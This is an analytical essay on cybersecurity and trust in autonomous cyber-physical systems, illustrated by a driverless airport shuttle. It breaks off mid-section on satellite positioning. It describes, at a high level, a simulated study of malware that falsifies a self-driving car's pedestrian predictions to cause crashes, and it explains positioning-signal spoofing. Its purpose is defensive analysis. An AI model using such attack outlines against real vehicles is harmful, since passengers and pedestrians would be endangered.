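# Why Insecure Systems Cannot Be Trusted: Cybersecurity and Trust in Autonomous and Cyber-Physical Systems

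## Trust, trustworthiness and vulnerability: the terms

In a cyber-physical system, software reads sensors and moves or changes things in the physical world. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots, automated insulin pumps and the controllers that open valves in a chemical plant. Many of these systems are also autonomous, meaning they choose their actions without step-by-step human direction. People who ride in such machines, work beside them or wear them have to depend on software they cannot inspect, and attackers can sometimes interfere with that software or with the signals it reads. Researchers in cybersecurity and trust study how far the possibility of attack undermines the case for depending on the machine. They draw on psychology to understand how people come to trust machines, and on security engineering to understand how attackers make machines fail.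 Psychologists and security engineers both use several of the same words, including "trust" and "vulnerability", but mean different things by them.

### A driverless airport shuttle

One example of an autonomous cyber-physical system is a small electric shuttle that carries ten passengers between an airport terminal and a car park two kilometres away. It has no steering wheel and shares its road with baggage trucks, taxis and pedestrians. Cameras, laser and radar rangefinders, and a satellite positioning receiver measure where it is and what surrounds it. Its computer uses these readings to estimate where nearby people and vehicles are heading, chooses a path and a speed, and controls the motors, brakes, steering and doors accordingly. As the shuttle moves, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle repeats many times a second. An operator in a control room monitors several shuttles over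 a radio link, can order any of them to stop, and sends them new maps and software.

So the shuttle senses, decides, acts and communicates. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines these systems by the same four parts, under the names sensing, computation, actuation and communication. It adds that the work is time-sensitive, which matters for the shuttle because a correct decision to brake is useless if it comes a second late.

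Autonomy is a separate property, and so is artificial intelligence. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a rule-based autopilot, which is autonomous but uses no AI, and a recommendation engine, which uses AI but is not autonomous. The shuttle is cyber-physical and autonomous, and it uses machine learning to recognise pedestrians.

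Passengers are only some of the people with a stake in it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) also lists operators, regulators, developers and "unintended users". On the airport road, an unintended user is the traveller who drags a suitcase across the shuttle's path and depends on its brakes without ever having agreed to.

### Trust and the things that resemble it

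The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do a particular thing that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. The last condition fits the shuttle passenger, who has no steering wheel. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applies the idea to machines and treats trust as an attitude that comes before this willingness. The person expects an agent to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

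The difference between the two is easier to see in the sequence that Lee and See borrow from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. A traveller has read that the shuttle has gone two years without a collision (belief). She expects it to get her to the terminal safely (attitude), plans to take it (intention) and boards (behaviour). Lee and See place trust at the second step and Mayer and colleagues place it nearer the third, but neither treats it as behaviour. A working definition that could fit both accounts is that trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when its failure could harm them.

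Some would object to applying the word "trust" to machines at all. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to a party that the truster sees as acting with a will of its own, which a shuttle lacks. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) partly accept this objection. They keep "trust" for automation to which people attribute intent and suggest "reliance" for the rest. One could also argue that passengers are trusting the manufacturer and the airport rather than the shuttle. The dispute matters less when attackers are involved, because somebody's intentions are behind a hijacked shuttle, whether or not the shuttle has any of its own.

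Reliance, in the more usual sense, is the act of depending on something, and either reliance or trust can exist without the other. Lee and See note that operators may trust a machine but leave it switched off because they have no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. Mayer and colleagues observe that coworkers may cooperate because they have no alternative, and so appear to trust one another. Similarly, a traveller who is late for a flight and finds no bus running will board a shuttle she does not trust, so passenger numbers are poor evidence of trust.

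Trust also differs from confidence, a distinction Mayer and colleagues take from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People are confident when they never consider an alternative, and they trust when they see that they might be let down and go ahead anyway. By that test, most people who step aboard the shuttle looking at their phones are confident in it but have not yet had to trust it. News of a hacked shuttle at another airport could quickly make them aware of the risk, and boarding would then require trust.

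Acceptance is the decision to use a system or to allow its use, and it does not require trust. An airport may accept a shuttle because it costs less than a bus and a driver, and passengers may accept it because the airport chose it. Chance and colleagues treat users' trust as necessary for successful adoption, which is plausible for a product people can refuse. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict his reaction, but this does not make them willing to bring him bad news. Similarly, a shuttle that never gave way to pedestrians would be predictable, but that would not give pedestrians a reason to trust it.

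### Trustworthiness and calibration

Trust is an attitude or willingness in a person. Trustworthiness is the property of a system that deserves trust. Jacovi and colleagues hold that either can exist without the other. They also hold that a system is trustworthy only with respect to some "contract", meaning a stated behaviour that people expect from it, and that it is trustworthy to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. The shuttle might be trustworthy for stopping at a marked crossing in daylight but untrustworthy for keeping passengers' travel records private.

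Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with actual trustworthiness. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the automation's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Above the diagonal, trust exceeds capability and people misuse the automation by relying on it where they should not. Below it, they neglect automation that would have served them well.

Suppose the airport's safety manager has eighteen months of logs from the shuttle's runs on this road, in rain and fog, and a report from an outside team that spent weeks trying to break into the shuttle's radio link. She lets the shuttle carry passengers in the rain. Her trust is justified because it rests on good evidence that the system will do what she relies on it to do.

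A control-room operator shows excessive trust if, after watching many uneventful trips, he stops comparing the position the shuttle reports with the picture from its cameras. If the positioning receiver then develops a fault and the shuttle gradually leaves its lane, he won't find out until it hits a kerb. Lee and See describe a similar real case, in which the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

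Insufficient trust also causes harm, but the harm is less visible. An attendant at the car park presses the emergency stop whenever anyone walks near the shuttle, although it has braked in time in every trial. Queues grow, and the airport goes back to buses, which have a worse accident record. Lee and See give the historical example of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

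A person can also trust a system the right amount for a bad reason. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to imagine a change in the system's trustworthiness and ask whether the person's trust would change too. In their example, a user trusts a computer program because it has an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good programs often go together, since both cost money, but this user would go on trusting the program after someone had ruined its predictions. The same is true of a passenger who trusts the shuttle because its seats are clean. An intruder who alters the braking software overnight makes the kind of change the test imagines, but the seats are still clean, so the passenger still trusts the shuttle.

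Such a passenger comes to no harm while the shuttle stays sound. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, although warranted trust will mostly be appropriate. A lucky match is not enough for justified trust, because the person must actually have evidence for it. Lee and See sort the information on which people base their trust into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how its algorithms work, and whether they suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). People also infer one kind from another. For example, eighteen months of clean logs are evidence of performance, but the safety manager will naturally infer from them that the algorithms are sound.

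Calibration also has a time dimension, which Lee and See call temporal specificity. It is high when trust follows the automation's capability from moment to moment, and low when trust reflects only long-run capability. Attacks make high temporal specificity hard to achieve, because a shuttle can lose its trustworthiness the second an intruder gets in, while its passengers' trust still reflects last year's rides. Experiments are needed to measure how much people's trust changes after an attack.

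### "Trusted" in the security engineer's sense

A security policy is the set of rules about who may do what to a system. For the shuttle, it might include the rules that only the control room can order it to move off and only the manufacturer can change its software. Security engineers call a component "trusted" when its failure can break the policy. A component can be trusted in this sense whether or not it deserves trust, and whether or not anyone has any attitude towards it. In the shuttle, the chip that checks the manufacturer's digital signature on each software update is trusted, because if it accepts a forgery, someone other than the manufacturer can change the software. The server that checks operators' passwords and the technician with the maintenance laptop are also trusted.

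In this sense of the word, an airport's security engineers want less of the shuttle to be trusted, because the failure of any trusted component lets an attacker through. That sounds odd to anyone used to the everyday sense, in which the airport's publicity department wants people to trust more of the shuttle.

Trusted components are often ones that nobody has thought about. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, recalls Ken Thompson's demonstration, about four decades ago, that a subverted compiler can add hidden behaviour to the software it produces. A compiler is the program that translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run. A programmer will not find the hidden behaviour by reading her own code, however carefully, so she depends on the compiler whether or not she has thought about it.

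Governments noticed the gap between "trusted" and "trustworthy" early. In the 1980s, the US Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (the Orange Book) graded computer systems from D (no security) to A. In *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, DiLuoffo and Michalson (2021) describe this scheme and its successors and find them too narrow for robots. They argue that an assessment of an autonomous machine has to cover the whole system: its hardware, software, AI layer and the suppliers of all these parts, since a trusted component can be in any of these places.

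### Vulnerability, threat and attack

"Vulnerability" is even easier to misread, because the term is central to both fields but means something different in each. For Mayer and colleagues, trust requires vulnerability, which means having something important to lose, so the vulnerable party is the passenger. In security engineering, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system break its intended rules, so the vulnerable party is the shuttle. It is clearer to speak of the passenger's "exposure" and keep "vulnerability" for the flaw.

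Exposure and flaws vary independently. A passenger in a flawless shuttle travelling at forty kilometres an hour is still exposed to harm, if only from a burst tyre, while a shuttle full of flaws exposes hardly anyone if it is locked in a shed. If the airport caps the speed at walking pace, it reduces the exposure but leaves the flaws, whereas a software repair removes flaws but leaves the exposure. A flaw can also lie outside the code. Dykstra gives the example of a weak password, where the vulnerability lies in the relation between a mechanism and the people who use it. Similarly, a control room whose staff share one login has a vulnerability even if all its software is correct.

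A threat is a possible source of harm, such as a thief, a resentful former employee or a hostile state. An attack is an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. A threat model describes who might attack and with what access, skill and resources. One threat model for the shuttle might cover a bored teenager beside the road with cheap radio equipment, and another might cover a technician who has been alone with the vehicle for an hour. A shuttle can withstand the first attacker and be helpless against the second, so calling it "secure" is incomplete without a threat model, just as calling it "trustworthy" is incomplete without a contract.

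Threat models usually cover what attackers might do as well as who they are. A common checklist is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its name comes from the initials of six types of attack, each of which violates a different property that a secure system should have.

| Type of attack | Property it violates | Example on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A counterfeit positioning signal gives the shuttle a false location |
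| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder alters the stored map or the braking software |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An operator denies having sent an order, and the logs cannot settle the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider reads passengers' journey records |
| Denial of service | Availability | Interference cuts the radio link, and the control room can no longer order a stop |
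| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Someone with a maintenance login gains the power to drive the vehicle |

Spoofing means passing off a false signal or identity as genuine. Tampering means changing a system's software, hardware, stored data or model without authority. Each has its own row in the scheme. Unauthorised control, which means directing a system's actions without the right to do so, fits less neatly. The closest category is elevation of privilege, but unauthorised control is an outcome that an intruder can also reach by spoofing an operator's identity or tampering with the software that checks orders. Attacks on real machines tend to combine several types, so the scheme works better as a list of questions to ask about each part of a system than as a way to classify attacks.

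### How the standards define trustworthiness

The ISO/IEC vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It lists fifteen characteristics that may contribute, including security. The list is illustrative, and according to a note, different characteristics apply in different settings, so the definition does not by itself require a trustworthy product to be secure.

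NIST's framework for cyber-physical systems has a shorter list that explicitly includes security, along with privacy, safety, reliability and resilience. Its working definition of trustworthiness, quoted in Packt's *Trustworthiness of an IIoT system*, is the "demonstrable likelihood" that a system performs as designed "under any set of conditions". Taken literally, those conditions would include every possible attacker, and no shuttle would meet the standard. Under a less demanding definition in NIST's computer security glossary, a thing is trustworthy if it is worthy of being trusted to fulfil whatever critical requirements apply to it.

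The words "verifiable" and "demonstrable" in the ISO/IEC definition make evidence part of trustworthiness itself. In the ordinary sense, a shuttle that will never hit anyone deserves trust even if its makers cannot show this, but under the ISO/IEC definition it is not yet trustworthy. Máté and colleagues take the same view when they divide trustworthiness into ability, which is dependably doing the intended thing, and assessability, which is the extent to which people can check. *A Short Introduction into Trustworthiness* (2018), from the journal of the Industrial Internet Consortium, goes further and defines trustworthiness as the degree of confidence one has that the system performs as expected. This definition does not separate a system's trustworthiness from an observer's confidence in it, so a good advertising campaign could make the shuttle more trustworthy without changing the shuttle.

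The two standards bodies also define security differently. ISO/IEC define it as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to cause harm or damage. NIST's definition also covers unintended access and change, such as a cleaner unplugging the wrong cable. ISO/IEC define safety as not endangering life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions", but an attacker need not keep to those conditions. ISO/IEC also list authenticity, availability and integrity alongside security, as if they were separate from it, whereas the STRIDE scheme treats them as things a secure system protects. The ISO/IEC list makes security look like one merit among many, which a buyer might trade for a little more usability, but security cannot be traded in this way if an insecure system cannot be trusted.

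Researchers have not agreed on which list of characteristics is right. Máté and colleagues reviewed 128 works and found schemes with as few as five characteristics and as many as forty or more, though security concerns appeared in every field they examined. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, they judged that users largely do not consider security when deciding whether to trust the machine. They therefore removed security from the users' list, keeping only privacy for models with cameras, but kept it as essential for the certification agency.

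## The argument that an insecure system cannot be trusted

Many engineers think it is wrong to ignore security when deciding whether to trust a machine, as owners of robot vacuum cleaners may largely do. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), which drew together a series of workshops supported by the US National Science Foundation, states without qualification that nobody can trust an autonomous system to do what it should while it remains open to cyberattack. It argues that a secure system is one that behaves as designed even when someone attacks it, so security is a necessary condition for assurance.

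Safety engineers have a similar slogan, "if it's not secure, it's not safe". *Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) explains it by distinguishing safety engineers, who protect the surroundings from the system, from security engineers, who protect the system from its surroundings. On the airport road, the safety engineer tries to keep the shuttle from hitting the traveller with the suitcase, while the security engineer tries to keep that traveller, or someone dressed like her, from interfering with the shuttle. If the security engineer fails, an intruder can undo the safety engineer's work.

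The claim that an insecure system cannot be trusted is best read as a claim about what people have good reason to believe. Taken literally, it is false, because a shuttle with a badly protected radio link might run for ten years and hurt nobody. Even so, the shuttle's passengers may lack good reason to expect it to be safe. Netkachova and Bloomfield defend a similarly modest claim, that a justification of a system's safety is "incomplete and unconvincing" if it leaves security out.

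### The argument in premises

Nothing about trust follows from a definition of "secure" alone. Topcu and colleagues need some further premises, and with those filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's trust in a system is justified only if they have good grounds to expect it to behave properly in the conditions in which they use it.
2. Those conditions can include attackers.
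3. An exploitable flaw lets an attacker choose how the system behaves.
4. Evidence from operation without attackers puts no limit on how often, or how badly, the system will misbehave once an attacker exploits the flaw.
5. So nobody who has only that kind of evidence can justifiably trust a system that may contain an exploitable flaw.

Premise 1 restates the definition of justified trust and makes the conditions of use explicit. Eighteen months of logs from rain and fog give the safety manager good reason to expect the shuttle to brake in rain, but little reason to expect it to brake in snow if it has never snowed at the airport.

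The second premise is hard to deny on a public road, where anyone can walk up to the shuttle or park beside it with a radio. Topcu and colleagues list adversaries among the things an open environment may contain. Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that the air gap, a complete separation from the outside world, is often a myth, although engineers have sometimes cited it as the reason their machine is out of reach. The shuttle has no air gap, since the control room sends it maps and software by radio.

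Premise 3 holds only for flaws that lead, alone or in combination, to something that matters. A flaw in the screen that shows passengers their departure gates may give an intruder access only to that screen. But flaws can combine. *No Safety without (Cyber-)Security!* (2020), a blog post by microkerneldude, a specialist in secure operating systems, describes how this happens in cars. A car has several internal networks, with entertainment on one and critical controls on another, but some devices connect to more than one of them. An intruder who enters through the entertainment network can attack one of these devices and use it to move toward the critical controls. A flaw in the departures screen can therefore be considered harmless only if someone has checked what else the screen connects to.

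The conclusion is also narrower than it looks. Suppose the outside team that spent weeks attacking the shuttle's radio link missed a flaw. The safety manager then has good evidence that the shuttle is secure, even though it is vulnerable. Her trust is justified but mistaken, just as a doctor can be justified in relying on a test that gives the wrong result. Step 5 does not apply to her, because some of her evidence comes from people who were trying to break in. It does apply to the passenger who has only heard that the shuttle has gone two years without a collision. The phrase "cannot be trusted" does not distinguish between these two cases. If the shuttle is supposed to withstand attackers who could use the flaw, it is untrustworthy even if nobody knows about the flaw, but whether a person's trust in it is justified depends on that person's evidence.

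Premise 4 is the most contentious. Most of the evidence people have about machines comes from ordinary use, and it would be surprising if millions of trouble-free miles provided none.

### Random faults and deliberate attacks

The microkerneldude post gives a first-hand account of a visit by a delegation of Australian academics to a car-testing facility in another country. Their hosts showed them test tracks with a wide range of road surfaces and described the safety recalls that their tests had triggered. When asked how much of the testing concerned cybersecurity, the hosts answered "nothing".

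The post traces this attitude to traditional safety engineering's assumptions that faults are random, rare and independent of one another. These assumptions are reasonable for tyres and bearings. If a shuttle has two braking computers and each breaks down on one day in 10,000, both break down on the same day about once in 100 million days, or roughly 270,000 years. Engineers build very safe machines out of moderately reliable parts by multiplying small probabilities in this way.

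The multiplication is valid only if the two breakdowns are independent. If both computers run the same flawed software, anyone who can use the flaw to stop one can stop both, and the second computer gives no protection. Software faults also do not occur at random. The same sequence of inputs will generally trigger the same fault again (a few faults depend on timing that is hard to reproduce), so an attacker who learns the sequence can cause the failure at will. Faults are also common. The post gives a rule of thumb of one to five per thousand lines of code, and perhaps 0.3 in unusually well-engineered software. A program of 100,000 lines would therefore contain between 100 and 500 faults, or about 30 if it were unusually well engineered.

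An attacker can do more harm by choosing the target and moment of an attack, as an experiment on driving software illustrates. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) tested malicious software that briefly falsified a simulated self-driving car's estimate of where a nearby pedestrian or vehicle was heading. In some runs, the software picked its target, time and duration at random. This forced emergency braking in 3 of 131 runs (2.3%) and caused no accidents. In other runs, a program called RoboTack used the same kind of interference but chose the target, time and duration to create a hazard. It forced emergency braking in 640 of 851 runs (75.2%) and caused accidents in 299 of 568 (52.6%).

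These results come from a simulator in which the malicious software was in place from the start, so they show what an intruder could do once inside, not how hard it is to get in. They also show that a car can withstand nearly all randomly injected errors and still be easy to crash deliberately, so an engineer who ran only the random trials could have missed the weakness.

### What 270 million miles can show

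The record of Waymo, the American robotaxi company, is a good test of premise 4. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million of those miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Even the smaller of these advantages is clearly evidence of safe driving.

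Waymo's figures may not also be evidence of security, because they count crashes and would omit a hijacking that ended without one. Even if nobody hijacked a Waymo car in all that distance, how low a rate of hijacking would that support?

The usual calculation treats each mile as an independent trial with the same small probability *p* of a hijacking, so the probability of *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* that fits the record at the 95% level. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* for small *p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 270 million miles, the upper bound is about 1.1 hijackings per 100 million miles. A passenger's chance of being hijacked on a five-mile ride would be at most 1 in 18 million.

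Kalra and Paddock did nearly the same calculation for fatal accidents in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. They found that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, the 2013 rate on American roads. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95% confidence here means that if the true rate were above that bound, the chance of seeing no deaths over that distance would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound.

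Zhao and colleagues also explain that the model behind such bounds assumes that every mile carries the same chance of failure, that what happens in one mile does not affect any other, and that neither the vehicle nor its surroundings change. They acknowledge that this is an approximation but find it acceptable in many practical cases. The approximation works for burst tyres. If they caused 5 accidents per 100 million miles, a fleet would average 13 or 14 such accidents in 270 million miles. The chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 700,000, so a record with none would almost rule out a rate that high.

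Suppose someone discovers a flaw in the cars' software in March and waits until a holiday weekend in December to use it. Every mile driven in between is free of hijackings, just as it would be if the flaw did not exist. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first, and here a clean record is certain under both. The clean miles therefore give an observer no reason to change the probability she gave such an attacker in March. Driving ten times as many miles would cut the rule-of-three bound to a tenth, but it would not make such an attacker any less likely.

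The calculation that works for tyres fails for this attacker because an attack has no fixed chance per mile to estimate. The chance is zero until the attacker acts, and then it may be close to one for the cars within reach. The figure of 1 in 18 million would still fairly describe the average past ride, but it would not measure the risk to a passenger who boards in December.

Premise 4 goes too far, though, because not all attackers are patient. If vandals were constantly trying to take over Waymo cars and each attempt had a reasonable chance of working, some would have succeeded by now and somebody would probably have noticed. The clean record would therefore be evidence that crude attacks, which many people can try, are unlikely to work. Using that evidence would require knowing how many people tried, how skilled they were and whether the company would have detected a success. A thousand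 serious attempts that failed would be better evidence of security than another hundred million miles in which nobody attempted an attack. A more careful premise is that evidence from ordinary operation does not show any limit to what an attacker who can wait for the right moment could do.

Extrapolating from past miles has problems even without an attacker. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test driving supports a reliability claim only if all of it used the same version of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned against drawing firm conclusions from Waymo's past miles because the company's software changes constantly (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Statisticians can carry some confidence over from an old version to a new one, but an update can introduce a security flaw that no earlier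 mile could have revealed. The level of detail in the logs also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when it should not or by failing to intervene when it should. It finds that if a log records only that a failure occurred and not which kind, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

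Events in California in November 2026 show that safety evidence may no longer apply when conditions change. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. Six days later, after a separate incident involving highway patrol cars, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua reports that, according to Waymo, the incidents led to no injuries or collisions. The incidents do not make the surface-street figures wrong, but those figures do not measure how safe the cars are in freeway construction zones or under attack. Waymo does not rely on the figures alone. It describes the crash data as a look back at performance and uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

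### Ten thousand vehicles at once

An attack can also affect many more machines at once than an accident. Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer has sold 10,000 of them to airports around the world. In one case, each shuttle has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous breakdown on any day. In the other, the shuttles never break down, but they all share a flaw, and on any day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone exploits it and takes over the whole fleet. On average, one shuttle a day fails in both cases (10,000 × 1/10,000), but in the second case all 10,000 fail together, about once every 27 years.

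| | Independent breakdowns | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failed shuttles a day | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the daily number | About 1 | About 100 |
| Days with no failures | About 37 in 100 | 9,999 in 10,000 |
| How often ten or more fail on one day | About once in 25,000 years | About once in 27 years |
| How many fail on such a day | Almost always ten or eleven | All 10,000 |
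| Chance of ten years with no failures | Practically zero | About 69% |

A passenger who cares only about her own ride faces the same risk in both fleets, a 1 in 10,000 chance that her shuttle will fail on any given day. Everyone who has to deal with the consequences should see a large difference. An airport can replace one broken shuttle with a spare, and the local hospital can treat the passengers from one crash. But spares are useless if they have the same flaw, and ten thousand simultaneous failures would leave the manufacturer's engineers with every customer asking for help at once.

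The last row connects the fleet with Waymo's miles. If breakdowns are independent, the manufacturer learns about the problem within days and can start fixing it. If the vehicles share the flaw, the manufacturer will more likely than not go ten years without an incident, and its sales staff will cite that record to new customers.

The 1 in 10,000 daily chance of an attack is an invented figure, chosen to make the averages match. Real attackers do not strike at random, and one who could choose the day would probably pick one when the attack would do more damage, such as during a storm or a holiday. So the shared flaw is, if anything, worse than it appears in the table.

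Many autonomous vehicles can fail at once without an attacker. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes 23 Waymo cars that lined up behind a van on a San Francisco street. The van had apparently parked in their lane, and a double solid line kept them from passing it. Twenty-three human drivers would probably not all have waited, but the cars did because they have the same software and were in the same situation. A faulty update could stop a whole fleet in the same way. Attackers make shared flaws more dangerous because they can look for one and decide when to use it.

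### Objections

Many people first object that the argument proves too much. By the microkerneldude rule of thumb, any large program has dozens of faults, some of them exploitable. If a vulnerable system cannot be trusted, nobody can trust a car, a pacemaker or an aeroplane, and a standard that every system fails cannot help a safety manager choose between two shuttles. Topcu and colleagues come close to accepting this conclusion. They write that until engineers resolve the security problems, "there cannot be much faith" that an autonomous system will behave as intended, and they point out that an attacker needs only one vulnerability while the defender has to guard against many.

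Trust does not seem to require a flawless system. People reasonably trust their front-door locks, although a locksmith can open most of them in minutes, and they trust bus drivers, whom a criminal could threaten or bribe. They need grounds to think that likely attackers will fail or be unable to do much harm. A fault in a shuttle may be impossible to reach from outside, take a week alone with the vehicle to exploit, or give access only to the departures screen. Someone has to find out what each kind of attacker could actually do, because two shuttles with the same number of faults may differ greatly in this respect.

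A second objection is that the flaws exist but attackers probably have little reason to exploit them, for example to hijack a car-park shuttle. Netkachova and Bloomfield wrote in 2016 that attacks causing outages or physical damage were still relatively rare, and they counted only three public cases. One was Stuxnet, the malicious software that interfered with an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and another was an intrusion at a German steelworks. In the third, on 23 December 2015, intruders disconnected 30 electricity substations in Ukraine and left 80,000 customers without power. Some alarming claims have also turned out to be exaggerated. In 2013, a security researcher used an Android phone to take control of an aircraft in a flight simulator, but the rebuttal was that the same method would not work on real, certified flight systems.

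A safety manager can reasonably consider who has a motive to attack a shuttle, rather than plan for every possible attacker. But the absence of a motive is weak support for trust that has to last, because someone can gain a motive even if the shuttle stays the same, for instance when the airport dismisses a technician or a head of state visits. Attacks can also become easier as better tools, including AI, make flaws quicker to find. A ten-year-old shuttle's radio link can become easy to break into even if its brakes work as well as new. Netkachova and Bloomfield observe that security controls weaken as attackers become more capable, which may shorten the useful life of installed equipment.

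Other critics say the focus on security is misplaced because accidents hurt more people than attackers do. Control Global's *Secure-by-design is not the same as safe-by-design* makes this case with medical devices. One was an insulin pump that patients controlled from an iPhone app. The vendor had tested the pump and the app for cybersecurity, and nobody attacked them, but the app kept crashing and the phone kept restarting it. The repeated radio traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. By April 2024, 224 injuries had been reported. A fault in a heart pump's controls and a calibration error in a spinal surgery robot together caused another ten reported injuries.

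These cases show that a secure system can still be unsafe. They do not contradict the thesis that security is necessary for trust, because a necessary condition need not be sufficient. If the critics mean that manufacturers should spend more on ordinary safety engineering and less on security, they may well be right for many products. But a comparison of past injuries has the same weakness as Waymo's mileage figures, since it reflects how often people have attacked so far and misses attackers who are still waiting. The insulin pump also shows that safety and security problems overlap, because a fault that drains the battery by accident would do the same harm if somebody learned to trigger it on purpose.

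The word "cannot" also seems too strong. Trust comes in degrees, so a flaw ought to reduce a passenger's trust without eliminating it, though it is hard to say by how much. For random faults, engineers can use the miles driven to estimate how far to trust the system. Zhao and colleagues can combine that mileage with an engineer's partial prior confidence, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is below some target, and derive the most cautious conclusion consistent with both. For attacks, hardly anyone has the statistics to form such a prior.

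A safety manager can still act on a degree of trust without measuring it, by limiting what an attacker could do. She might cap the shuttle at walking pace, or give the attendant an emergency stop that cuts the power without using software. She then relies less on the vulnerable parts and needs less evidence about them. Reimer told Sataua that people accept a technology more readily when they understand its limitations, which suggests that passengers could accept partial trust if the airport told them what the shuttle can't do.

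### Trust for a task, against a threat

With these concessions, the thesis becomes narrower and much easier to defend. A person is justified in trusting a system with a task only if they have good grounds to expect it to perform that task in the conditions of use, including under the attacks covered by a reasonable threat model for those conditions. Topcu and colleagues supply most of this version elsewhere in *Assured Autonomy*, where they write that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and that this context includes the threat model.

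Whether a system deserves trust depends on the task, because a flaw can make it unfit for one purpose and leave it fit for another. Netkachova and Bloomfield note that engineers design many safety-critical systems to stop when something goes wrong, which makes it fairly easy for an attacker to put them out of service. If a shuttle halts whenever its radio link fails, an attacker with a jammer can strand it. Passengers could not trust it to get them to a flight on time, though it may still deserve trust not to run anyone over.

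The threat model matters for a similar reason, but it also gives the manufacturer a way to cheat. Any shuttle is secure against a weak enough attacker, so a company could make its claim true by leaving out all the dangerous attackers. The standard of "reasonable" has to rule this out, and the airport should ask for a reason for each omission. It may be fair to leave out an attacker who would need a month and a laboratory to make one shuttle hit a wall, because the same person could do as much damage with a stolen truck. That reason doesn't hold if the month's work would give control of all 10,000 shuttles, since nobody could steal that many trucks at once. It also doesn't justify leaving out the technician who spends an hour alone with the vehicle every week.

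## Spoofing: false signals and false identities

In a spoofing attack, someone passes off a false signal or identity as genuine. An attacker with radio equipment beside the airport road can misdirect the shuttle this way without breaking into it. Even if the shuttle's software is unaltered and its brakes work perfectly, it acts on its sensor data, so false input can lead it to make a decision that would be sensible if the input were true.

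Jamming is cruder than spoofing. A jammer transmits enough radio noise that a receiver can no longer pick out the signals it needs. A jammed positioning receiver reports no position, and the shuttle can respond by stopping, but a spoofed receiver keeps reporting positions as usual, so the shuttle has no signal to stop. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, where they explain that a spoofed receiver appears to work while its coordinates are false.

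Sensors also give wrong readings when nobody is attacking them. Random noise scatters readings around the true value, and software can remove much of it by averaging. Other unintended errors are steadier. A satellite signal that bounces off the terminal building travels further than one that comes straight to the receiver, which typically puts the calculated position out by a few metres. Raymaker and colleagues contrast this with spoofing at sea, which can displace a ship by kilometres, but the size of an error does not reliably show whether it is an attack. An attacker can choose an error small enough to pass for a reflection and keep it pointing towards the kerb for as long as necessary.

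### Position from travel times

Each navigation satellite broadcasts where it is and what time its clock shows. A receiver on the ground notes when the signal arrives, works out how long it travelled and multiplies by the speed of light to get the distance. The satellites' clocks are extremely accurate but the receiver's is not, so the result contains an error:

measured range = true distance + clock error × speed of light

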